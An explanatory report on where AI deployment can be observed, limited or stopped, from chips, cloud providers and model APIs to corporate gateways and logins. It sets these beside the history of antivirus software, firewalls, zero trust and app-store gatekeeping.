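# Control points for governing AI deployment: cloud platforms, APIs and access controls

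## What is a control point, and where does the AI stack have one?

A control point is a place in the technical chain between a computer chip and a user where one party can observe, permit, limit or stop the use of an AI system. The chain exists because most people who use advanced AI do not run it on their own machines. They type into a website or a work application, which sends the text over the internet to a data centre, where a very large model computes a reply. Several companies may handle the request, and each has some control over it.

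Engineers use the word "stack" for the layers that such a service depends on. At the bottom of the AI stack are specialised chips. Above them are the data centres that house the chips, and the cloud providers, which rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Machines in the data centres store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Running a model to answer requests is called inference. Other software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests in and answers out while the weights stay on the provider's servers. At the top are the application and the user, along with the user's identity and permissions.

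Work on control points in the internet predates today's AI stack. Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, a law article about illegal pornography and pirated files, divided the path of data across the internet into five phases: the source, the source's internet provider, the shared middle of the network, the recipient's provider, and the recipient. Zittrain argued that the phase at which someone intervenes strongly affects the strengths and weaknesses of the attempt, and that anyone who wants to block material has to find the party that is both legally answerable and practically within reach. Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, started from the position of governments, which shape the internet indirectly by using law, procurement and research money to influence the companies that shape it directly. One therefore has to ask who has direct control, what options they have, and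 how others can influence them. Similarly, a government that wants to keep an AI model from some user usually needs a company to refuse access.

Trade publications sometimes use the term more narrowly. SC Media, a security news outlet, uses "AI control points" to mean places within an organisation's AI system, such as its data, prompts and tool permissions, where the organisation can apply or check its own requirements. These places are also part of the chain, at its upper end.

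### Four things a party can do at a control point

A party that holds a control point can see who sent a request, when, and perhaps what it contained. It may also admit or refuse users before they start, limit what they do once admitted (by capping the volume of requests, say, or filtering answers on some subjects), and withdraw access later.

A company or tool often has some of these abilities without the others. A company that rents out computing hardware can cut off a customer whose work it cannot read, while an auditing tool may copy every message but be unable to block any. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between cloud providers' roles as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

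### One request, from a bank to a chip

Suppose a bank employee asks an AI assistant, built by the bank's own developers, to summarise a loan file. This application has more context than any other point in the chain, because it has information about the employee, the file and the purpose of the request. The bank can also use it to narrow the request before any data leaves its systems. OpenAI's guide *Safety best practices* suggests limiting the length of user input or replacing free text with a drop-down menu.

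The company login checks who the employee is before the application opens. Microsoft's *Analyze and investigate sign-in logs to troubleshoot access issues* explains that a sign-in record in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, includes the application's name and the access policies that applied, and that an administrator can set a policy to block access. The login provides good evidence of identity but none of content, because it happens before the employee has asked anything.

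The request then passes through a gateway, a server that stands between the bank's applications and the models they use. Microsoft's gateway can authenticate each application, screen prompts for harmful content, and limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) each consumer may use. Its logs hold token counts, the model's name and, optionally, the messages themselves. Whether they identify the employee depends on the application. In Microsoft's sample configuration, the gateway copies a user ID from a field that the application has to fill in, and enters "N/A" if the field is missing. Access can be withdrawn very quickly at this point. Microsoft's *Configure AI Gateway in API Management for Azure AI Foundry* describes an arrangement in which the gateway has a single permission to use the model, and revoking that permission immediately blocks every call through the gateway,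 including calls from users who did nothing wrong.

The bank controls the request until it reaches the model's API, where the developer, in this example OpenAI, takes over. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, sorts requests by risk. OpenAI can then hold back an answer while it runs more checks, return an error, block one end user, or cut off the whole organisation. It normally cuts off an organisation after a warning and about seven days of further high-risk requests.

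OpenAI's customer, though, is the bank. OpenAI can tell the employee apart from thousands of colleagues only if the bank attaches a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one person without naming them. The identifier is optional, and without it OpenAI may be unable to limit a penalty to the person responsible. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, documentation from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, describes passing the same kind of code to two other developers, Anthropic and Meta.

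What a cloud provider can see depends on what it is selling. One product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw computing power on which the customer runs its own software. If OpenAI rents machines this way, the cloud provider's customer is OpenAI, and the provider does not see the bank that OpenAI serves. According to Heim, Fist and colleagues, cloud providers collect billing details, hours of use, power consumption and network traffic, but they typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data, by design. They can therefore close an account easily, but in 2024 they could not block one particular model inside it without looking at what the customer was running.

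Cloud providers also sell access to finished models, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter. AWS, not the developer, now handles the bank's text.

Even that arrangement depends partly on contract terms. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Bedrock customers who wanted this Anthropic model had to let their prompts and outputs be sent to Anthropic and stored for 30 days, with human review. Under the later terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS itself keeps the text for up to 30 days, may review it, and does not share it with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can also suspend a customer that breaks the terms or ignores its questions. So a list of who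 can read what at each layer describes current contracts as much as technology, and it can go out of date in a few months.

At the end of the chain, a chip processes the request. The chip's manufacturer ordinarily learns nothing about the request, because its chance to exercise control came earlier, when it sold the chip. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why control at that point is useful. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to acquire or use unnoticed; a seller can withhold a physical object; chips and their use are easy to measure; and several steps of production have very few suppliers, sometimes only one. The paper also discusses chips that could make fast connections to only a limited number of others, which would prevent anyone from assembling them into a giant cluster. No such chips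 existed at the time.

### Knowing the customer

The customer changes at each sale in this chain. The chip maker sells to the cloud provider, the cloud provider sells to the developer or the bank, and the developer sells to the bank. This limits know your customer (KYC), a practice that many proposals for governing AI rely on. The term comes from banking and means verifying who a customer is before and during service.

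The checks vary widely in depth. For companies that build applications on its models, OpenAI treats registration and a login as the normal minimum, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card lowers the risk further. At the other extreme, Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest modelling checks on the few customers who rent the most computing power on what banks call enhanced due diligence, which can involve commissioning intelligence reports to find out who ultimately owns or controls a company. Even a check this thorough identifies only the paying customer and doesn't show what that customer's own users are doing.

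### What makes a control point useful

A control point is more useful to a regulator when few companies hold it, since an authority can supervise five companies far more closely than fifty thousand. The holder needs visibility, which is enough information to tell harmful use from ordinary use, and selectivity, which is the ability to stop one user or one kind of request without affecting the rest. Speed also matters when harm is already under way.

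Reversibility is the ability to undo a decision to grant or refuse access. It can be missing where users might expect it. OpenAI, for example, states that it cannot currently unblock an individual safety identifier after blocking it. Finally, difficulty of bypass is how much money, time or quality a determined user would have to give up to get the same capability elsewhere.

The table entries below are rough judgements, and the boundaries between layers are less clear than they look in a table. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models.

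| Layer | Holders | Visibility | Selectivity | Speed | Reversibility | Cost of going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very few | Sales, but not use | Coarse: a buyer or a country | Slow; chips already sold keep working | Low once sold | High |
| Cloud (IaaS) | A few giants, many smaller firms | Account, machine hours, power, traffic; not content | A whole account | Fast | High | Medium: another provider or one's own machines |
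| Model weights | One developer and its hosts, until release | None after release | All or nothing | Only before release | None after release | High before release, almost nothing after |
| API | One developer or a few hosts per model | Content; the individual only if the customer passes on an identifier | A request, a user or an organisation | Seconds to days | Mostly high | Medium: a new account or a different model |
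| Application and gateway | Every organisation has its own | Content, purpose and often the person | Very fine | Immediate | High | Low if staff can reach a model another way |
| Identity and permissions | Every organisation has its own | The person and the application, not content | A person or an application | Fast | High | Low: a personal account |

No layer does well in every column. Chips have the fewest holders and the coarsest controls. A bank can regulate its own staff in fine detail, but those controls don't address the bank's own conduct or people who don't work for a bank. The API is middling on most counts, but it is the only layer where a small number of companies can usually read the content and act on individual requests. It keeps that advantage only while the weights stay private.

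### Serving a model or publishing its weights

A developer can serve a model through an API or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, made an early case for serving models through an API. The chapter responds to a debate about which research results AI developers should publish. It argues that this question was too narrow because a model is both information, which people can copy, inspect and pass on, and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, an arrangement Shevlane called structured access. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through a web page and an API.

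On this account, selective publication cannot limit recipients to good uses, because anyone with enough information to run the model at all can use it for any purpose. The developer also cannot take the information back if a danger is discovered later, or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

Structured access therefore needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses could try to remove medicine from the training data, but it could also vet its users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, since someone with the weights can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. API users don't have the weights, but they might still train a new model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The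 developer can hinder this by limiting the number of queries.

Shevlane considered whether safeguards could remain in place after a model is downloaded. Researchers had tried encrypting the weights, so that the model performs well only with a secret key, and making a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that retraining would ruin it. Shevlane judged this approach difficult, and later assessments are similar. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, holds that it is much harder to restrict access to trained models than to chips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of risk after release as irreversible. Once a model is published, users no longer need an API to reach it, so the remaining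 control points are mainly the chips, the cloud and any rules set by the user's own organisation.

Publishing a model has benefits, as Shevlane acknowledges. Outside researchers can examine an open model and build on it, while an API gives them only what the developer chooses to offer. Serving a model also takes infrastructure that a university laboratory may not have. The more serious objection is that structured access concentrates power in developers, who have a commercial interest in the decisions they would make about other people's access.

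Shevlane gives two answers. First, open release spreads the freedom to use a technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Second, the people best placed to exploit a freely available system are often those who already have power. An employee, for example, cannot simply put the boss under AI surveillance. Both are fair points against the assumption that openness equalises power, but neither makes the developer accountable. For accountability, Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies set standards for who gets access to what, roughly as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to minors. The argument for the API as a control point therefore depends on outside institutions. Governments are not a neutral remedy either. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warn, in the case of computing power, that centralised control invites abuse by regulators and governments as well as by companies.

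## How did earlier computing platforms create markets for security?

Most of the control points in a company's use of AI are older than the AI. Logins, gateways and cloud permissions grew out of products that companies bought to protect personal computers, then office networks, then machines rented from cloud providers. Each platform exposed something new, and security vendors looked for a place to check whatever might do harm.

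### The personal computer and the virus scanner

A personal computer of the 1980s ran almost any program, including ones its owner didn't know about. If it started up with a floppy disk in the drive, it ran the code in a small area of the disk called the boot sector. According to Alan Solomon's *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, two programmers realised in 1986 that they could replace this code with a program that copied itself onto other disks. Their virus, Brain, did little more than copy itself. Later viruses attached themselves to ordinary program files, and some deleted data.

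At first there was hardly a market for antivirus software. Solomon, whose company sold an early antivirus program, recalls that sellers first appeared in 1988, often charged as little as $10, and sold few copies. Peter Norton told an interviewer that year that viruses were an urban legend, but in 1990 the software company Symantec launched Norton AntiVirus.

Much of the demand for antivirus software came from a scare over Datacrime, a rare virus discovered in 1989 that would damage a hard disk if it ran after 12 October. Newspapers exaggerated the danger, and the Dutch police sold a detector at police stations for a dollar, then had to recall it because it gave false alarms. Large Dutch companies asked IBM what it was doing about viruses, and in September 1989 IBM sent its customers its internal scanner with a letter of explanation. Many big companies then scanned their computers for the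 first time. They found very little Datacrime, but some found other viruses. Large software companies entered the market soon afterwards, mostly by selling smaller firms' programs under their own names.

The scanners searched each file for strings of bytes known to come from viruses. To find such a string, a researcher took a virus apart and picked out perhaps 24 bytes that appeared in every copy and were unlikely to appear in anything else. Scanners therefore missed any virus that nobody had analysed yet, and the list of strings grew quickly. Solomon counted a couple of dozen viruses at the end of 1989 and about a thousand two years later. In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote several viruses that encrypted themselves differently in each copy. All the copies shared at most two consecutive bytes, too few for a scanner to search for, so it had to run a series of logical tests on each file instead. Some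 vendors couldn't write such tests, and the tests were more likely than string searches to flag uninfected files.

Disks could arrive from anywhere, so each PC needed its own scanner. By the late 1990s most had one, yet infections kept rising. The NCSA (1997), a computer security association, surveyed 300 North American organisations and found antivirus software on 73% of machines, up from 60% a year earlier. The rate of infection was also growing. Route Fifty's *Virus siege increases on feds' servers, PCs* (1998) reported that the following year's survey found the software on 98% of PCs, but 48% more incidents in January and February than in the same months of 1997.

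The scanners may still have been useful. One of the survey's organisers thought that better monitoring explained the high number of reports, and average server downtime in large outbreaks fell from 348 minutes in 1996 to 43 in 1998. Vendors' own figures deserve more suspicion. Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993), which presented a survey of programmers done without vendors' help, complained that antivirus marketing had hidden the true extent of the problem.

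E-mail then let viruses spread faster. ZDNet's *Virus infections multiply* reported 88 infections per thousand computers in February 1999, up from 32 a year earlier, and more than half of the 1999 infections came by e-mail. But e-mail also passed through a company's mail server, where one scanner could check everybody's messages. Microsoft eventually took over basic virus scanning on the PC itself by including an antivirus scanner in Windows, starting with Windows 8 in 2012. Specialist companies still sell more elaborate products to businesses.

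### The office network and the firewall

*Simple and Flexible Datagram Access Controls for Unix-based Gateways* (Mogul, 1989) pointed out that a plain internet connection let outsiders reach every machine in an organisation, so every machine had to be secure. Some organisations had tens of thousands of poorly managed machines. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) reported that a sweep of 1,300 machines at AT&T's Bell Labs found more than 300 with at least one known security hole.

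Guarding the connection to the internet was easier. Cheswick's colleagues had put a single machine, a gateway, between AT&T's internal network and the internet and removed most of the services it offered to outsiders. Cheswick described the result of this kind of protection as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". In 1988 the Internet worm, a program that spread by itself from machine to machine, failed to get through the gateway because it relied on flaws in two programs that the gateway did not run. AT&T was also lucky, because it had a second, unguarded link to the internet, and the few machines that had a record of the link went offline before the worm could use it.

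A gateway of this sort is called a firewall. It consists of one or more machines through which all traffic between two networks must pass, and it blocks some of that traffic. The simplest version is a packet filter. Data crosses the internet in small packets, each with a header that gives its source and destination addresses. The header usually also includes a port number, which indicates the service the sender wants (23, for example, means remote login). The filter compares each header with a list of rules.

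Chapman's *Network (In)Security Through IP Packet Filtering* (1992) works through an example. A company wants a nearby university to reach the machines for a joint project and nothing else on its network. One part of the university's network is insecure and full of intruders. The company's administrator writes these rules:

| Rule | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whole university (135.79.x.x) | Project machines (123.45.6.x) | Permit |
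| B | Insecure part of the university (135.79.99.x) | Whole company (123.45.x.x) | Deny |
| C | Anywhere | Anywhere | Deny |

The router, the device that forwards packets between the networks, goes down the list and applies the first rule that matches. If a packet arrives from the insecure part of the university for a project machine, rule A matches and the packet goes through, as the administrator intended. But some routers of the time reordered the rules to put the most specific sender addresses first, which moved rule B ahead of rule A and blocked the same packet. Rule B was unnecessary, because rule C already blocks everything that rule A does not permit. An administrator who added rule B for extra safety could cut off legitimate users on one make of router but not on another.

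Even a correct list has limits. Senders can fake their addresses, Chapman warned, though a router can at least drop packets that arrive from outside with an inside address. Ingham and Forrest explain in *Network Firewalls* that a packet filter also cannot distinguish between people, because it works with a machine's address, which is a poor substitute for the user's identity. AT&T's gateway relayed mail and a few other services instead of passing packets through, and outsiders who wanted to log in needed a calculator-sized device, costing about $50, that computed the answer to a random challenge. Such gateways gave tighter control, but somebody had to write software for each service that passed through them.

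Network equipment makers had a basic form of firewall before there was much of a market for one. By 1989, Mogul noted, most and perhaps all commercial gateways, including Cisco's, could filter packets. Digital Equipment Corporation turned its in-house firewall into a product and delivered the first one to a chemical company in June 1991. Ranum (1992), writing at Digital, argued in *A Network Firewall* that no company should connect its private network to the internet without a firewall. Check Point's 1994 firewall let administrators set rules with a mouse instead of editing text files. Firewalls later became commodity products that almost anyone was supposed to be able to run, though Ingham and Forrest observed that the graphical interfaces often left users with the same complicated rules. Equipment makers, specialist firms and operating-system makers all supply firewalls.

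### Why the perimeter weakened

Guarding the connection made sense as long as the people, machines and data were all behind it. It also meant trusting everyone inside, because the firewall never handles traffic between two internal machines, as Keromytis and Prevelakis explain in *Designing Firewalls*. An intruder who got past the firewall could move from one machine to the next.

By 2011 Google had decided this arrangement no longer suited it. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) gives several reasons. Employees worked from home, hotels and buses, and had to reach the office through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that in effect extended the office network to wherever they were. Laptops brought infections into the network. Contractors needed some internal services but not others. Google had also begun to use software as a service (SaaS),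 applications that the seller runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet, so some of the company's data was no longer behind its firewall.

Google responded by no longer trusting requests just because they came from its own network. Its new system, BeyondCorp, checks every request, not only the first, and decides access based on what Google knows about the user and the device. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) describes moving Google's internal applications onto the open internet. According to Tishbi and colleagues, putting the basics in place alone took several years. Bad records about staff or devices led to wrong access decisions, and a fault in the system could hold up the whole company because every request now went through it.

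The general name for this approach is zero trust, a term coined by John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. The idea is older, and a group called the Jericho Forum was publicising the weaknesses of the perimeter in 2004. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, compares the old model to an airport, where passengers go through one security check and everybody in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the check closer to whatever needs protection.

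In the NIST design, a policy engine decides whether to allow access and a separate enforcement point carries out the decision. When an employee tries to open the payroll system from a laptop, for example, the engine checks the employee's account, the condition of the laptop, the time of day and any unusual behaviour. The enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection, and can close it later if, say, the laptop turns out to have a known flaw. Permission to use payroll gives no access to anything else. In its guide, NIST doesn't expect firewalls to disappear, and assumes that most organisations will run a mixture of old and new systems.

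### The cloud and the badly configured account

An employee can make a company's cloud files public by changing one setting. Cloud providers address this risk with a "shared responsibility model". In AWS's version, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the product. A customer who rents raw machines has to keep the operating system up to date, while the seller of a SaaS application does that for its customers. In either case the customer decides who gets an account and what that account may do, so when an employee leaves a file open to the public, it is usually the customer's fault.

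The systems that handle those decisions are called identity and access management (IAM). Companies already kept directories of staff accounts for their office networks, but in the cloud, permissions control much of the access that walls and cables once limited. These permissions apply to programs as well as people.

InfoQ's *Governing AI in the Cloud* sets out a policy for an AWS storage area that holds training data for AI models. AWS refuses every request unless a rule allows it. One rule in the policy allows a particular program to read the files, but only through one designated private connection. Other rules deny access to any file that has no classification label, is not marked as approved for AI, or is labelled "Restricted".

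Suppose the program requests support transcripts labelled "Internal" and approved for AI. The allow rule applies and no deny rule does, so AWS releases the file. Next, the program requests a payroll file labelled "Restricted" that somebody has mistakenly marked as approved. The allow rule applies again, but so does a deny rule, and AWS refuses the request because a deny always overrides an allow. Finally, a thief steals the program's credentials and requests the transcripts from another network. No deny rule applies, but neither does the allow rule, because the request came by the wrong route. AWS refuses it unless the customer has granted access through another policy. The order of the rules doesn't matter in AWS, because one deny is enough wherever it appears in the list, which avoids the problem in Chapman's firewall example. The article says that order does matter, but this contradicts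 its own account of how AWS treats denials.

As companies bought more SaaS applications, staff collected more passwords, and administrators had more accounts to close when someone left. Single sign-on deals with both problems. An employee signs in once at the company's login service, which gives each application a digitally signed statement of who the employee is. The application checks the signature instead of requiring its own password. The company can stop new logins to all of these applications by closing one account, but a failure or break-in at the login service can also affect all of them. Microsoft's Entra is one such service, and independent firms such as Okta compete with it.

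Single sign-on covers only the applications that a company knows about. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) notes that employees had long brought their own devices and signed up for online services before their employers had any rules for them. A cloud access security broker (CASB), a category that the research firm Gartner named around 2012, sits between an organisation's staff and the cloud services they use. It reports which services people visit and can block some of them. Bello and Hastings write that it can also enforce rules when someone sends confidential material to an unapproved service. According to an InfoQ article, however, a CASB may show that staff used OpenAI five hundred times yesterday, but not what they sent, and it misses models that the company runs itself. The article recommends using a CASB to find out what people use and IAM to enforce the rules.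 Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of cloud services, also sells a CASB.

Other products, known in the trade as cloud security posture management, look for mistakes in the customer's own cloud accounts, such as a file store that anyone can read. They rely on the cloud providers' APIs, which let a customer (or a tool acting for one) list its machines, files and permissions. Venture in Security's *It's complicated* credits these APIs with much of the rapid growth of Wiz, founded in 2020, and its rival Orca. With them, a security company could collect data from several clouds, convert it to one format and check it all in the same way.

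Google announced that it would buy Wiz in March 2025. AgentScout's *Privacy Security Funding Wave* (2026) dates the acquisition to March 2026 and gives a price of $32 billion, the most Google has ever paid for a company. Wiz also checks accounts on other companies' clouds, so the purchase made Google a security supplier to its competitors' customers.

### Does every platform shift create a security market?

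The day after Google announced the Wiz deal, Menlo Ventures' *The Next $100B Cybersecurity Opportunity* (2025) said that the internet, mobile and the cloud had each produced a new set of leading security companies, and that AI would be next. Menlo is a venture capital firm and has invested in several of the companies its article recommends. Lightspeed, another investor, has made much the same argument, saying that SaaS led to cloud access security brokers (CASBs) and the public cloud led to companies like Wiz. Greylock and a16z also present AI as the latest platform shift for security. All four firms make money if customers and other investors accept this argument.

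Fortune (2025) reported that nearly all of the 14 new early-stage companies on its list of promising security start-ups focused on AI, but the magazine had created the list with Lightspeed, a venture capital firm. Cota Capital's *Seraphic and CrowdStrike* cites a Gartner estimate of $184 billion for the whole cybersecurity market, but that total doesn't show how much of the spending any particular shift in computing caused.

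The claim is still partly right. Antivirus software, firewalls and cloud security tools all became real businesses, and customers bought them to address risks that were absent or much smaller on the earlier platform. The high price of Wiz, a cloud security company, also supports the claim.

It is harder to defend the claim that every platform created a market for security. Mobile is on Menlo's list, but phone makers handled much of smartphone security themselves through their app stores. Network equipment included packet filtering before anybody sold it as a separate product. The antivirus business took off because of a virus that almost nobody caught, so a market can grow out of fear more than harm. The infection figures of the late 1990s suggest that it can also grow without making its customers safe.

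The delay between businesses adopting a technology and adopting security for it varies too much to plan around. Venture in Security says it is usually three to five years, but its own dates for the cloud suggest a longer gap. AWS launched its first service in 2004, and the security companies Lacework and Wiz began in 2015 and 2020. The length of the gap depends on whether one counts from the technology's launch or from its wide use in business, and a generous choice of dates can make almost any case fit. Accounts of this kind also start from the companies that succeeded. The same article imagines a founder in 2005 choosing between building for AWS and building for SoftLayer, a rival that later became part of IBM's cloud. Most investors' histories would leave out a founder who chose SoftLayer.

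AI has already departed from this pattern in that investors did not wait for the technology to settle. About a year after ChatGPT's release, Venture in Security described AI security start-ups raising $50 million to $100 million with an early product and no significant revenue, although nobody yet knew which attacks would matter or how much protection AI developers would build in. Demand has also sometimes preceded supply. In Holmes's *AI Threats Raise Demand for Cybersecurity Products That Don't Exist (Yet)*, sellers and investors said that tools to protect companies from the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) did not yet exist.

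### Late controls, narrow places and platform owners

Security controls came after adoption in all three shifts, and customers were partly responsible. According to Directions on Microsoft's *Why E-Mail-Borne Viruses Have Become So Dangerous* (2000), most organisations had once thought cheap, popular and insecure operating systems worth the risk. This was reasonable while viruses took weeks or months to spread by disk, but by the time e-mail increased the risk, organisations had already installed these systems.

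Once companies wanted protection, they tended to put it where one check could cover many users. Rose and colleagues write that US government agencies used to enforce their rules at large "choke points" because this gave the most effect for the effort. E-mail gave the PC its first such point, and the office had one in its internet connection. When staff and data moved out of the office, the login was one of the few things staff requests still had in common.

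Platform owners then took over many of the controls, or had them from the start, as AWS did with permissions for its own services. Independent sellers have lasted best where customers use several platforms and want the same rules on all of them, although Wiz served such customers and was still acquired.

These histories are a weaker guide to controls that the customer does not want. A company buys a firewall to protect itself, so it wants the firewall to work. But when a developer or government restricts what people may do with an AI model, it often faces users who would rather get round the restriction. Rose and colleagues note that zero trust is likewise meant for an organisation's staff and partners, not the general public.

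## What happened when platform owners became gatekeepers?

Platform owners often impose controls on others, such as rival software makers, app developers and website operators. Some of those affected have taken their objections to courts and regulators, so there is a fairly good record of how private gatekeepers use their power.

### Windows and the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages the memory, the disks and all running programs, so code inside the kernel can watch or stop almost anything else on the machine. This makes it attractive to both virus writers and security companies. Security companies used to alter parts of the Windows kernel, including the system service table, a list the kernel uses to handle requests from programs, such as a request to open a file. A security product could change an entry in the table to inspect requests before Windows acted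 on them.

Microsoft used a feature called PatchGuard to block changes to the kernel in the 64-bit versions of Windows. The dispute peaked in 2006, shortly before the release of Windows Vista. Microsoft argued that PatchGuard kept attackers out. According to eWeek, the antivirus companies McAfee and Symantec complained that it kept them out of the kernel too, and that Microsoft had not given them what they needed to build equally effective products another way. Two Gartner analysts, quoted by IT World Canada, saw "a legitimate concern". Some security products needed the kernel to watch programs for suspicious behaviour, and Microsoft sold no products of that kind, so the rule put none of its own products at a disadvantage.

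Channel Insider's *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* defended Microsoft, pointing out that it had left 32-bit Windows alone, largely out of consideration for companies like McAfee, and accusing McAfee of implying that the restriction covered every version of Vista. But Microsoft was in a weak position in Europe, where regulators had ruled in 2004 that it had abused its monopoly. Redmond Channel Partner's *Symantec to EU Microsoft Trying To Shut Out Security Rivals* (2006) reported that Symantec had gone public to pressure Microsoft and had said it might complain formally to the European Commission. Microsoft then pledged to give its rivals the same kind of kernel access as before, but McAfee told CDRinfo that Microsoft had not kept the promise.

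Security companies continued to run code in the kernel. In July 2024 one of them, CrowdStrike, sent its customers an update that it had not tested properly, and their machines crashed as soon as they started up. Windows can close an ordinary application that fails and keep running, but a fault in the kernel stops the whole machine. Warren reports in *Microsoft calls for Windows changes and resilience after CrowdStrike outage* that about 8.5 million PCs went offline. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage in the billions of dollars and lists governments and critical infrastructure organisations among the victims.

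CrowdStrike had much the same power as a platform owner because it could change the software on millions of machines at once. A security company needs to send updates quickly because new attacks spread quickly, but this means a bad update also reaches machines just as quickly.

The outage strengthened Microsoft's old argument for keeping other companies' code out of the kernel, but rivals could still object that Microsoft sells security products that compete with theirs. This time Microsoft moved more cautiously. Partners and regulators had pressed it not to act alone, according to TechYes, and it met security companies in September 2024 to discuss the changes. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that in July 2025 selected vendors would get a preview of a system that lets antivirus products run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications. BornCity's *Microsoft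 blocks virus scanners from kernel access* (2025) explains that vendors in Microsoft's partner programme also had to test their incident response and follow safe procedures for releasing updates.

Microsoft has not closed the kernel to outsiders. David Weston, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the work, said in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that customers and governments had asked for an alternative to running in the kernel. Offering an alternative is less than a ban. Neowin's *Microsoft is changing a Windows kernel policy that's been around for decades* describes a tighter rule. From April 2026, Windows by default stops loading kernel drivers that rely on an old approval scheme. Microsoft retired the scheme in 2021, but Windows still trusted its certificates.

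### App stores

Apple controlled which apps could run on the iPhone from the start of its App Store, so it didn't have to take anything away from app developers. It does this partly through code signing. Each app carries a digital signature, computed from the app's contents with a secret key. The phone checks the signature before running the app, and blocks the app if somebody has altered it or if Apple does not recognise the signer. Apple reviews apps before allowing them into the store, and code signing makes it hard to get around its decisions. Android phones check signatures too, but Google has traditionally let developers sign their own apps and distribute them outside its store, Google Play.

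According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. About 443,000 of the submissions violated privacy rules. Apple also closed 193,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud. In the same year, Google blocked 1.75 million apps from Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

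Counts of blocked apps show that reviewers are busy, but not how many bad apps they miss. Google (2025) reported blocking 2.36 million apps in 2024, and the total fell by about a quarter the next year. Google presents its recent figures as evidence that its rules deter bad developers, but the total would also fall if reviewers missed more bad apps. A more useful figure is the 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play that Google's scanner found on Android in 2025. It suggests that installing apps from outside the store is risky, although Google has an interest in that conclusion.

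Independent tests give a better idea of what gets through. Apple and Google both ban apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2026, researchers at the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched the companies' app stores for words like "nudify" and tested the results. They found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in photographs. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites the group's estimate that these apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, part of which went to Apple and Google. The group's follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, reported that each company removed more than two dozen apps after hearing of the findings, so both could evidently act quickly once someone else had identified the apps.

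Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested 155 apps by hand that put one person's face on another's body. These apps have an innocent purpose, whereas a search for "nudify" will naturally find the worst apps. Of the 155, 109 would produce a sexual image of someone who had not agreed to it, and another 16 refused some attempts but not others. Zeng, quoted in beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used to* (2026), said that nobody took precautions, from the makers of the underlying AI models to the app developers and the stores. Many developers also advertised on pornography sites while keeping their store descriptions tame.

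An app store has more influence over a single well-known app. In January 2026 Apple privately warned xAI that it might remove the company's chatbot, Grok, from the App Store for generating sexualised deepfakes. Apple rejected xAI's first revised version and accepted a second, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. The threat got a large company to change its product within weeks. But the public learned of it only because NBC News obtained Apple's letter to three US senators, so outsiders could not judge at the time whether Apple had been too lenient or too harsh.

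### Security and commissions

Apple uses its App Store to collect money as well as to check apps. It has charged commissions of up to 30% and has argued in court that they partly pay for app review (9to5Mac). Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020, claiming that the store was an illegal monopoly. Epic lost on most points (Park, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal in Epic App Store Case*), but in 2021 the court ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere.

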